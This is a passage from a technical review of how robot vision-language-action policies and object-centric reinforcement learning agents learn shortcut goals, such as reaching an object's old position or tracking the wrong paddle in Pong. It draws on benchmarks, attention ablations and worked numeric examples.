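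If the tracker jumps to a neighbouring cup, the robot may competently lift the wrong one, and the current image won't reveal the mistake. Molmo2's errors were often sudden jumps of this kind in the path it wrote. If the tracked position moves farther between frames than a cup could, the robot could treat that as a sign that it has lost the target.

A correct record also helps only if the agent uses it. When Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B both the tracker's record and the video, its accuracy on the synthetic cup game fell from 100% to 38%, because it followed its own reading of the video. An external tracker can also make a capable model less accurate. GPT-6.1 solved 92.5% of the real clips on its own but 71.0% with Track, Then Bind.

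*Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models* (2026) describes a shell game played with a real robot. A person covers a block, slides two cups past each other, and leaves the robot to lift the cup covering the block. In a related trial, someone moved the block and hid it again. A version of the robot's policy that kept the full visual history lifted the cup that had covered the block the first time. The same version succeeded in all 20 trials of another task, uncovering two red blocks in the order a person had covered them. That task required it to remember the order of events, but the blocks stayed in place.

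## Robots that locate an object and reach for its old place

A robot can pick up a packet of butter in plain view without a memory, by finding the butter in the camera image and moving its gripper there. Many vision-language-action models pick up the right object almost every time in the scenes they trained on, but reach for where it used to be after someone moves it. At least one of these models can apparently still locate the moved object while its arm goes to the wrong place.

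### High scores in a familiar layout

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Developers train a policy on demonstrations and test it on the same tasks, with barely visible shifts in the objects' positions. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed that a high score on this test proves little. When they removed the bottle of salad dressing that a policy had to pick up, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm moved almost exactly as before.

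Their benchmark changes one aspect of a task at a time. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Guide, Act*, ran the model π0.5 through 8,000 episodes of it:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| The instruction has different wording | 92% |
| The objects look different | 80% |
| Objects trade places | 22% |
| The instruction asks for a different target | 25% |

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that the old movement still works after the first two changes but not after the last two. The 80% is weak evidence that π0.5 recognises an object in a new colour, because a policy that always went to the same place would also succeed. To learn whether appearance matters, an experimenter would have to repaint the object and move it in the same test.

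*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found a similar pattern. Extra objects on the table made little difference for five of them. Moving the target lowered success much more.

Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, had already described this as "spatial overfitting", in which a policy associates an object's name with where the object stood in the demonstrations. Li also tested whether policies could recombine what they had learned. The model π0 could put cream cheese in a bowl and put the bowl on a cabinet, but not put the cream cheese on the cabinet. It succeeded in 9% of attempts at 20 recombined tasks. Its success rate rose to 83% when Li blended the network's internal states from two familiar tasks, shifting from one to the other during the movement. This suggests that the policy had learned the necessary movements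 but did not combine them when given only the new instruction.

Newer models do better overall. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the changes in LIBERO-Plus, but large rearrangements of the scene remain a problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which adds changes made while the robot is working, still finds large weaknesses in models that score well on standard tests.

### The scene's old task or the object's old place

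A policy could return to an object's old place for two reasons. The familiar scene might trigger the movement that went with it in training, or the object's name, such as "butter", might trigger a reach to where that object used to be. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six policies two tests designed to separate these explanations, using five LIBERO tasks in which the arm puts a grocery item in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed, so that dropping the right item would not be counted as choosing the wrong one.

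In the swap test, the requested object traded places with another before the episode began, much as the toys did in Woodward's experiment with infants. In the new-instruction test, the objects stayed where they were, but the instruction named a different one. The researchers chose scenes in which the newly named object was not at its training place, the spot where it had stood in its own demonstrations. The gripper could therefore go to the object, to the object's training place, or to the place associated with the scene's original task.

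This table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of episodes:

| Policy | Swap: requested object | Swap: its training place | New instruction: original task's place | New instruction: named object's training place | New instruction: named object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
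| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

Each test ran for 100 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA and 200 with the others. In the remaining episodes, the gripper closed somewhere else or not at all.

The first five policies look alike in the swap test but behave differently when given the new instruction. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly repeat the scene's original task regardless of the instruction, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The three π models, from the company Physical Intelligence, respond to the instruction, but usually by going to where the named object was in training, which is an instruction shortcut. Only π0.5 reached the moved object in the swap test, in 42 of 200 episodes.

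Other results confirm that some policies barely use the instruction in familiar scenes. Zheng and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT lifted the original target in 90% of episodes when the instruction was blank. When the instruction named another object, the policy still lifted the original target in 94% of episodes and never lifted the named object.

In *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), π0.5 looks more like a scene-follower. After the instruction changed, it still went for the original target in 86.5% of LIBERO trials and 80.8% of real-robot trials. Three other policies each did so in over 96% of LIBERO trials. Two of those were world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change, so this training did not prevent the problem.

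The choice of scenes may explain part of the disagreement about π0.5. In this set of LIBERO tasks, the requested object was always in one of two places during training. The original target therefore often stands where the newly named object was in training. In those scenes, both shortcuts lead to the original target. Zhang and colleagues excluded such scenes. The two groups may also have tested differently trained copies of the model.

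### Sight adjusts the reach

The policies do more than replay a fixed movement. Chen and colleagues swapped two objects and also shifted them away from their usual spots. In all nine trials, π0.5 adjusted its reach to the shift but went to the wrong object, the one that was now near the requested object's old position.

A small displacement can therefore hide the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues moved three objects by different distances, leaving their old places empty, and measured how often each policy's gripper first closed on the requested object:

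| Policy | Less than 20 cm | 20–30 cm | More than 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% |

The part of π0.5 that produces actions gives more weight to the object when the gripper is near it, especially in the wrist camera's view. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sight can refine a reach already under way but seldom redirects it to a distant object. If so, a policy whose goal is to reach a particular place could pass a relocation test as long as the object stayed close to that place.

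### Where the name points in the image

The network inside π0.5 divides its input into tokens, which include pieces of the instruction and patches of the camera images. It also has tokens for the actions it is about to produce. Attention weights determine how much information each token draws from the others. Zhang and colleagues measured the attention weights from the tokens for an object's name to different parts of the image.

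When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, an object received 6.4 times the average attention when the instruction named it and 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In the four other policies they measured, a named object received between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. So π0.5 seems to perform visual grounding, which means finding the thing a word refers to in an image.

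The three π models started from PaliGemma, a vision-language model whose name attention also follows moved objects. After general robot training but before training on LIBERO, π0.5 still had this ability and the other two had lost it, so the LIBERO demonstrations did not cause the difference.

Like a successful probe, this attention doesn't show that the arm uses the information.

### Blocking two routes to the arm

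The instruction can influence π0.5's actions by two routes. On the image route, image patches draw on the instruction and the action tokens then draw on those patches. On the direct route, the action tokens draw on the instruction itself. Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, without changing the images or the words. They then repeated the swap test, again with 200 episodes per condition:

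| Blocked route | Reached the object | Reached it, stricter count | Closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image | 6 | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 104 | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 11 | 4 | 86 | 8 |

In two of the five tasks, the swap put the object where other tasks' targets had stood in training. A reach to that spot could be another shortcut, so the researchers left those reaches out of the stricter count.

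π0.5 did use what it had located, because blocking the image route removed all 29 reaches for the object in the stricter count. Blocking the direct route more than doubled them, to 64. The same instruction was pulling the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old place through the direct route, and the arm usually went to the old place.

This conflict doesn't show in familiar scenes. With the direct route blocked and the object at its training place, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes. In a separate run with the image route blocked, it succeeded in 213 of 250. Either route alone was usually enough, so training did little to favor the one that follows the object.

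The researchers also tested what information the direct route carries by giving the action tokens an instruction for a different object while the image patches kept the original one. When the target was orange juice, the gripper closed at the other object's training place in 16 of 50 episodes, compared with none under the original instruction. When the target was alphabet soup, the replacement did not draw the arm to a new place in the same way, but it weakened the arm's tendency to reach for the old one, and reaches to the soup rose from 21 to 41 of 50.

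The separation isn't perfect. With both routes blocked, the gripper still closed at the training place in 86 episodes, so the scene itself must also steer the arm there. Blocking only the object's name on the direct route barely changed the stricter count, which went from 29 to 30. The tokens for the other words probably already carried information about the object, since instruction tokens can draw on one another and on the image.

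With the direct route blocked, π0 still closed the gripper at the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never on the moved object. π0 and π0.5 often fail in the same way, but π0 seems to lack the visual grounding that could correct the mistake.

### Correcting the movement as it forms

With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still missed the object in many episodes, so Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the image route. Their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, works while the network produces its actions.

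The network produces ten actions at a time. It starts with random numbers and turns them into actions in ten small steps, and at each step it predicts a velocity v, which specifies how to change the numbers. The method makes two more predictions at every step, each with one route blocked, and uses the differences to estimate what each route contributes:

```
image effect:        v_g = v − v(image patches cannot draw on object names)
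direct effect:       v_d = v − v(actions cannot draw on the instruction)
corrected velocity:  v_new = v + a·v_g − b·v_d
```

The image effect uses only the main camera's patches. The researchers set a to 5 and b to 1, which amplifies the image effect and removes the direct one. The correction changes the arm's motion but not the command that opens and closes the gripper. It requires no further training and no information from a person about where the object is.

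Here is an example with invented numbers. Negative velocities move the arm left, towards the butter's old place, and positive ones move it right, towards the butter. Suppose the network normally predicts −0.2, but predicts −0.3 with the image route blocked and +0.1 with the direct route blocked. The image effect is then +0.1 and the direct effect is −0.3:

```
v_new = −0.2 + 5 × 0.1 − 1 × (−0.3) = 0.6
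```

The arm now moves right. An older method, Counterfactual Action Guidance, amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. If the two effects add up, the instruction contributes −0.2, and doubling that would change the velocity to −0.4 and send the arm left even faster. Similarly, with the alphabet soup, the older method cut reaches from 21 to 5 of 50, and most of the first grabs landed on the butter that stood in the soup's old place.

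Across all ten grocery tasks with swapped objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 reached the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The researchers had chosen a and b partly using episodes from this test, but the gain was similar on tasks and starting states they had not used, where the reaching rate rose from 18.2% to 42.5%. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

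The gains varied between objects. Reaches to the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50, while reaches to the BBQ sauce stayed at 0. The name "BBQ sauce" did not draw more attention to the sauce than other objects' names did, so there was no useful signal to amplify. Distance also remained a problem. In another set of tasks, for objects moved more than 30 cm, the method raised the reaching rate from 24% to 50%, and a push in the object's true direction raised it to 81%. Even with that push, the robot completed only 18% of these tasks.

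Zheng and colleagues tested more directly whether π0.5 can grasp objects in new places. In the position-change episodes, it lifted the target 42.3% of the time on its own and 93.1% of the time when a controller first moved the gripper above it. Most of its failures to lift the object therefore came from going to the wrong place. It also needed help finding the destination. It completed the task 42.3% of the time when the controller only helped it reach the object and 68.5% of the time when the controller also carried the object to the destination.

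In the practical system, GPT-6 Astra locates the object in two camera views, a controller moves the arm there, and π0.5 grasps it. Together with further training of π0.5, this raised success after position changes from 22.2% to 47.5%. The object's position now guides the arm, but that doesn't show that π0.5's own goal has changed, because other parts of the system choose the destination.

### Representing an object and acting on it

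A policy can represent which object the user wants without representing where it is. Jiang and colleagues trained probes that identified the requested object almost perfectly from the network's instruction tokens, even though the robots usually reached for a different one. The instruction contains the object's name, so this result shows that the network retained the name but not that it had located the object.

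In π0.5, the attention tied to the object's name follows the object when it is moved, and blocking the image route changes where the arm goes. The network therefore represents the object's position and uses it, but in most episodes that position does not determine the arm's destination. Mini and colleagues' maze network was similar. It had channels that tracked the cheese and influenced its moves, but it still often went to the corner.

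Editing a network can show that a representation has some influence, but that influence may not extend to which arm the robot uses. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) describes a robot policy that writes a plan before it acts. In 21 samples where the arm normally reached and the plan named a side, an internal edit switched the side in 17 plans. The robot still used the arm named in the instruction in eight of those cases and stopped in the other nine.

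Chen and colleagues redirected a robot arm running π0.5 by replacing all the internal state that the model's action tokens draw on with the state from another task. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 episodes, up from none, but it never completed the other task. The replacement state included the other task's image as well as its instruction, so the arm could have been heading for a place rather than for the object in front of it.

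Even when π0.5 reaches the moved butter, its goal may apply to anything that looks like butter, or to any actual butter, rather than to this particular packet.

### Demonstrations that require different reaches

More of the same demonstrations do not solve the problem. When Chen and colleagues increased the share of the original LIBERO data from 25% to 100%, success after a swap or a change of task stayed at least 34 points below success in familiar scenes. In those demonstrations, each instruction goes with a narrow range of movements, so the network can learn to match movements to instructions without having to find the object.

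To fix this, they paired the same instruction with scenes that require different movements. They mirrored or shifted the simulated scenes, transformed the demonstrated movements to match, and kept the movements that still completed the task. They also trained on each original and its altered version in the same update. Together, these changes raised π0.5's average success after swaps from 36% to 59%, and most of the gain came from the new data.

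The altered scene also has to look different enough from the original for the network to produce the correct movement. Mirroring one group of scenes from front to back changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image, and success in familiar scenes fell from 94% to 24%. Mirroring from left to right or adding a shift avoided this problem.

The researchers then tried the idea on a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations for each model. This table shows how often the robot succeeded with objects in places that none of the demonstrations had used:

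| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| One layout | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, with matched scenes in the same update | 35 of 40 |

The number of demonstrations was the same in each case, so the gain came from varying the layout and matching the scenes.

What the robot learns to distinguish depends on what varies in the new data. One group of simulated tasks always involved moving a bowl, and the altered scenes changed the bowl's destination. When the instruction asked for a new destination, the original policy put the bowl in the old one in 29 of 30 trials, while the policy with the new training did so in 3 of 30. But when the instruction named an object other than the bowl, both policies still picked up the bowl.

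## What object-based architectures change

Chen and colleagues made a robot arm more likely to follow moved objects by changing the demonstrations it was trained on. Another approach is to give the policy a description of each object as input instead of an image. An agent with this input can still learn to follow the wrong object, or only one property of the right one.

### Lists of objects

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. In 2008 Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman proposed an object-oriented version, in which a state is a set of objects, each with a class, such as "coin" or "wall", and values for attributes such as position. The effect of an action depends on relations between objects, so one rule about a player touching a wall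 covers every wall in the game.

Later agents often combine a list of objects with an ordinary neural network. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for Atari games. A program reads the objects from the game's memory and lists each one's class, size, orientation, main colour, and current and previous positions. Fixed formulas then compute relations such as distances and speeds. The researchers trained a small network to choose actions from these values, then converted it into a decision tree that a person can read.

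With some human guidance, SCoBots did at least as well as pixel-based agents on nine games. Their object lists were almost free of errors, and lists extracted from images would have more. When the researchers hid objects 5% of the time and added noise to their positions, a neural-network version still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo.

### Slot attention step by step

When nobody can supply a list, a network can learn to divide an image into slots. The usual method is slot attention, which *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) describes as repeated attention in which the slots compete for parts of the image. It works like this:

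1. An image network divides the picture into patches and describes each one with a list of numbers.
2. Each slot starts with random or learned values.
3. The method compares every patch with every slot, and divides the patch among the slots according to how well they match. The shares for each patch add up to 1, so one slot's gain is another's loss.
4. Each slot moves towards the weighted average of the patches it has won.
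5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat a few times.
6. During training, a decoder has to rebuild the picture, or the patch descriptions, from the slots alone. Its errors train the slots to keep the necessary information.

If x_j describes patch j and s_i is slot i, a simplified version of steps 3 and 4 is:

```
share of patch j:   a_ij = exp(s_i · x_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k · x_j)
new slot:           s_i  = Σ_j a_ij x_j / Σ_j a_ij
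```

The full method also uses learned transformations before the comparison and a small network to update the slots.

Suppose an image has one coin patch, (3, 0), and one gem patch, (0, 3). The two slots start out almost alike, at (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1):

| Round | Slot 1's share of the coin patch | Slot 1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | (1.94, 1.06) |
| 2 | 93% | (2.80, 0.20) |
| 3 | over 99.9% | (3.00, 0.00) |

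Slot 2 does the same with the gem. The small initial difference determined which slot got which object.

This procedure groups patches whose descriptions match the same slot. It has no definition of an object, so a group may not be a bounded thing in Spelke's sense. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm and its shadow shared a slot. Another encoder in the same study, VideoSAUR, split objects between slots and mixed them with the background.

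### Keeping a slot on the same object

If the encoder starts afresh on every frame, the coin may be in slot 1 in one frame and slot 2 in the next. A common remedy is to start each frame's slots from the previous frame's final values, so that a slot already resembles the object it held. Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) do this in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*. *Slot-MPC* (2026) also updates its slots from frame to frame, and it learns the starting values for the first frame.

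SlotContrast, the main encoder Nazirjonov and colleagues used, adds a training objective that compares slots in neighbouring frames and encourages each slot to stay on the same object. VideoSAUR does not guarantee that slots stay on the same objects, so a separate algorithm may have to match them afterwards by finding the pairing with the smallest total difference.

The choice between these methods can affect whether a goal is about an individual. Like LeWorldModel, the models in this study plan towards a picture of the desired outcome. Suppose the picture shows two identical blocks, with slot 1's block at 0 cm and slot 2's at 10 cm. The real blocks start in those places, but someone swaps them. If each slot follows its block, the average squared distance to the goal is:

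```
fixed slots:     ((10 − 0)² + (0 − 10)²) / 2 = 100
matched slots:   ((0 − 0)² + (10 − 10)²) / 2 = 0
```

If two look-alike blocks swapped places, a planner with fixed slots would try to put each one back. A planner that matches slots by similarity would count the goal as reached, because it accepts any block with the right appearance. The study's tasks had no look-alike blocks, so they didn't test this difference.

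A policy can also discard the information about an object's identity that a slot preserves. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, an agent whose policy gives the same output whatever order its slots are in. The policy's only input is the current slots, which the encoder computes from the current image. Like any policy without memory, it therefore cannot follow one of two identical coins through a swap.

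### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues gave an agent a list containing the ball and both paddles. The agent's decision tree showed that it often chose its moves by comparing its paddle's height with the opponent's, largely ignoring the ball.

The game's opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of its paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%, so an agent can do almost equally well in training by following either one. The researchers note that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

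When the opponent was hidden but left in play, both the agent with the object list and agents trained on pixels dropped to the level of random play. By the definition used in this report, the object-list agent's target was the opponent's paddle, because its behaviour followed the paddle rather than the ball when the two were separated. One could also say that the agent still wanted to reach the ball and used the paddle to estimate where it was.

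Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had made the pixel agents look sound. The maps marked the ball and both paddles but didn't show how the agent used each one. The decision tree did show this, and the object list made the problem easy to fix. After the researchers removed the opponent from the list and trained again, the new agent could play both the normal game and the one with the hidden opponent.

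The list had separated the ball from the paddle perfectly. It couldn't tell the agent which of the two mattered.

### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar problems in other Atari games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variants, made by changing values in the game's memory. Most of these variants should be no harder than the original games. For example, in Freeway a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars.

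The researchers compared agents with people on 15 games and one variant of each. They report 128 participants in the study description and 134 in the results. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variant for 15. People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze.

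This table shows typical scores in six original games and their variants. The silhouette agent receives an image that marks where the objects are but not their colours. Both agents learned with the same algorithm, PPO:

| Game and change | People | Pixel agent | Silhouette agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
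| Freeway: cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
| Pong: opponent freezes after its shot | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |

The silhouette agent withstood the colour changes, as expected, since it cannot see colour. But masks do not always give full protection, as a second agent with a different kind of object mask dropped from a score of 216 to 99 in the Breakout test.

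The object-based agents also failed under most changes to the game itself. SCoBots did best, losing less than 30% of their score on 9 of the 15 games. In Pong, the silhouette agent and the agent with the other mask both kept most of their score when the opponent froze. An object-based agent can therefore avoid learning the paddle shortcut, though the one with the unedited list did learn it.

Blüml and colleagues take the low scores as evidence that agents rely on shortcuts. That explanation fits Pong, but a low score alone doesn't show what goal an agent has learned. An agent that has always dodged moving cars may have the right goal but not know how to get around a parked one. In Kangaroo, the intended goal is to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points. An agent that learned to punch monkeys was pursuing what the designers had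 rewarded, and it scored nothing once the monkeys were gone.

The comparison with people has limits too. Everyone played the variant last, so practice may have raised their scores, although it could hardly explain a fivefold rise in Frostbite. In Pong, the participants' scores started so close to the random score of about −21 that they had little room to fall. The silhouette agent also trained on only 40 million frames, compared with the pixel agent's 200 million.

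Design choices other than object-based input can also help. IMPALA, a pixel-based agent with a larger network and a different learning algorithm, went from 33 to 35 when the cars stopped and from 9 to 6 when the Pong opponent froze. But it fell from 94 to −3 when its boxer turned red.

### Positions relative to the player

Most object lists give each object's coordinates on the screen, so an agent that has learned to reach a treasure on one platform may have to learn to do so again on another. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) subtract the position and velocity of a chosen object, the anchor, from those of every object. If the anchor is the player, a treasure five pixels to the player's right has the same recorded position wherever the two are on the screen.

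They trained agents on 13 Atari games, with five seeds each. A score of 0 in this table means random play and 1 means human level. The last two columns show how much of their score the agents lost in HackAtari variants and when the whole scene shifted on the screen:

| Agent | Score | Loss in variants | Loss after shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.69 | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, screen positions | 0.62 | 62% | 44% |
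| Simple network, relative positions | 0.77 | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, screen positions | 0.54 | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | 4% | 1% |

Agents given lists of objects with their screen positions did worse than the pixel agent in both the original games and the variants. The best agent scored much higher than the pixel agent in the original games, but held up only slightly better in the variants. The pixel agent's 7% loss is not directly comparable to the much larger losses in the 2025 study, because the two studies used different sets of games and measured losses differently.

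The loss after a shift is near zero because moving everything by the same amount leaves all the relative positions, and therefore the agent's input, unchanged. This result is not evidence about which object the agent has learned to pursue.

Relative positions rule out a fixed point on the screen as the agent's target, but the agent could still target a place defined by other objects. For example, an agent trained with a coin beside the right-hand wall could learn to approach the wall, which has its own relative position. Derstroff and colleagues note that fixed objects can serve as landmarks in this way.

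Someone also has to choose the anchor, and the choice affects performance. In a game of tag with several distractors, the agent caught its target 22.4 times per 500 steps when the player was the anchor and 20.7 times when the target was. It made only 0.7 catches with a distractor as the anchor and 1.4 with a fixed landmark, about the same as with ordinary coordinates (1.8). All these results assume that the program finds every object without error.

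### Good pictures and worse policies

World models can also describe objects separately. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, expected such a model to help a policy handle new combinations of features. Their model, DLPWM, learns from images to represent a scene as a set of particles, each with its own values for position, depth, size, transparency and appearance.

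The researchers compared DLPWM with DreamerV3, whose world model doesn't divide the scene into objects. One test used cubes, rings and L-shaped blocks in three colours. The models trained on seven of the nine combinations, with two held out. DLPWM reconstructed images of the held-out objects more accurately, with an error of 0.064 against DreamerV3's 0.096 on a measure of visual similarity. The two models predicted the next 15 steps about equally well.

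However, policies trained with DLPWM earned less reward than DreamerV3's in a task where a robot arm lifts a cube. They learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it.

To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the object. The object's codes for position, size and appearance began to change about ten frames before contact, when only the arm's nearness could have affected them. A policy that had learned to respond to certain values would then receive different ones at the moment it needed to close the gripper.

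In their abstract and introduction, the researchers call this drift a main cause of the poor policies, but in their results and conclusion they call it only a hypothesis. The drift occurred at the stage where the policies failed, but nobody tested whether removing it improved them. The researchers suggest giving the policy a running average of each particle's values alongside the current ones. They ran only two seeds and report policies only for lifting the cube. It is unknown whether a policy trained on red rings and blue cubes would go for a blue ring.

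### Better slots or better features

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested how the quality of the slots affects planning. They saved versions of the SlotContrast encoder at different points in its training, trained a world model on each, and measured how often a planner reached its goal. In PushT, where a dot pushes a T-shaped block, planning success correlated strongly with a score for how cleanly the slots separated the objects (r = 0.96), though the gains levelled off once the slots were good.

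The later versions had also trained for longer, so they may have improved in ways that the score doesn't measure. Slots that isolated objects cleanly helped the planner, but it could do well without them. Even though VideoSAUR's slots visibly failed to isolate the objects, planning with them succeeded 74.7% of the time, against 84.7% with good SlotContrast slots. Success with VideoSAUR rose to 85.3% when the model was also given the position of the dot it controlled and trained to predict some slots from others.

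In the cube task, the relationship levelled off early. The separation score depends mostly on the large robot arm and very little on the small cube, which is the goal object, so a slot encoder can get a high score while representing the cube poorly.

The researchers then changed colours, sizes, shapes and backgrounds without retraining the models. When the objects in PushT changed in appearance, the slot-based model's performance fell least, DINO-WM was close behind, and LeWorldModel, which learns its image features from scratch, did very badly. DINO-WM has no slots, but both it and the slot-based model use frozen image networks pretrained on huge collections of pictures, so most of the robustness probably comes from those networks' features. The small advantage over DINO-WM may not come from slots either, because the slot-based model used a newer version of the image network.

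Every model failed in PushT when the dot or the block changed shape. The models' goals may have been attached to shape. But a differently shaped block also moves differently when pushed, so the models may have recognised the block and still predicted its motion wrongly. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the block's outline in the image while keeping its physical shape the same.

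### Where slot-based agents do well

Some agents do learn well from slots. Nishimoto and Matsubara report that STICA learned faster and reached higher final scores than leading agents on two sets of tasks with many objects. In one set, Safety Gym, the agent sees the scene from its own viewpoint, so objects keep entering and leaving the image.

STICA stores the unchanging background separately, which leaves the slots free for things that move. Its policy also estimates how much each slot matters to the choice of action and attends more to the slots that matter most. The STICA paper calls this "causality-aware", meaning dependence between parts of the network's input, not causal inference. The estimate could be very high for the opponent's paddle in Pong, because the paddle is a good guide to action in the training data.

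Vakhitov and colleagues built ObjectZero, an agent that plans with slots. In one task, a robot finger has to touch a target object, and touching a distractor first ends the episode with no reward. ObjectZero learned this task faster than earlier slot-based agents and DreamerV3, but only about as fast as EfficientZeroV2, which has no slots. ObjectZero uses EfficientZeroV2's code and nearly all its settings, so comparing the two comes close to a direct test of adding slots. The two were also nearly equal in a block-lifting task.

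Both studies measured how well agents learned their tasks, but neither gave a distractor the target's colour or otherwise separated the properties an agent might use to recognise the target.

### A reward predictor with three equally good cues

Many slot-based agents learn to predict reward from their slots and train the policy on those predictions. Even perfect slots don't determine whether the agent's goal attaches to an object or to a surface feature.

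Suppose that each slot holds three numbers. Colour is 1 for yellow, shape is 1 for a coin, and position is 1 for the right-hand end of the level. Each is 0 otherwise. In training, the only rewarded object is a yellow coin at the right-hand end, so its slot is always (1, 1, 1). Every other slot is (0, 0, 0) and earns nothing. The predictor estimates the reward for reaching an object:

```
predicted reward = w_colour × colour + w_shape × shape + w_position × position
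```

Any three weights that add up to 1 predict every training reward perfectly. The weights (1, 0, 0) predict reward for anything yellow, (0, 1, 0) for any coin, and (0, 0, 1) for anything at the right-hand end.

The usual training method, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to its input. If the weights start at 0, they all grow equally and stop at 1/3. But if the encoder happens to record yellow as 3 instead of 1, the colour weight grows three times as fast as the others, and training stops at 3/11, 1/11 and 1/11, because 3 × 3/11 + 1/11 + 1/11 = 1. A yellow gem on the left now has a predicted reward of 3 × 3/11, or 0.82.

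This table gives the predicted reward for three test objects, each with one of the coin's properties:

| Encoder and starting weights | Yellow gem, left | Blue coin, left | Blue gem, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All properties recorded as 1, weights start at 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Yellow recorded as 3, weights start at 0 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Right-hand end recorded as 3, weights start at 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
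| All recorded as 1, weights start at 0.5, 0 and −0.2 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

All four predictors make no errors in training, and the slots describe every object correctly. The scale of the encoder's numbers and the random starting weights determine what the agent will seek, much as the seed affected which colour channel the pixel-based maze agents relied on. Real predictors are more complicated, but DLPWM's also has separate numbers for an object's position and appearance, and could rely on either.

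Slots make some goals easier to learn. Compare a scene containing a yellow coin and a blue gem with one containing a blue coin and a yellow gem. A predictor that receives only totals for the whole scene cannot distinguish them, because both contain one yellow thing, one blue thing, one coin and one gem. A predictor that multiplies a 0-or-1 value for "yellow" by one for "coin" within each slot gets 1 for the yellow coin and 0 for everything else. It can therefore assign value to yellow coins specifically, but it will reliably learn to do so only if the training rewards require it.

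With labelled properties, a designer can also remove a cue, as Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle. Deleting colour from the first predictor leaves weights of 1/2 for shape and 1/2 for position, so the designer would have to deal with position as well. Removing a cue is harder with learned slots. Each slot in Nazirjonov and colleagues' study holds 128 numbers, none of which is labelled as colour or shape.

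Even if the slots also encode each object's identity, the predictor can still value a copy. Suppose a perfect tracker gives each slot a fourth number, which is 1 only for the coin the agent has followed since the start. If that coin is always the rewarded one, identity is a fourth cue that fits the training data. With equal scales and weights starting at 0, each cue gets a weight of 1/4, and an identical coin in the same place still has a predicted reward of 0.75. To make the predictor value only the original, the designer would need training episodes in which the agent reaches a copy and gets no reward.

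## Do goals attached to objects generalise better?

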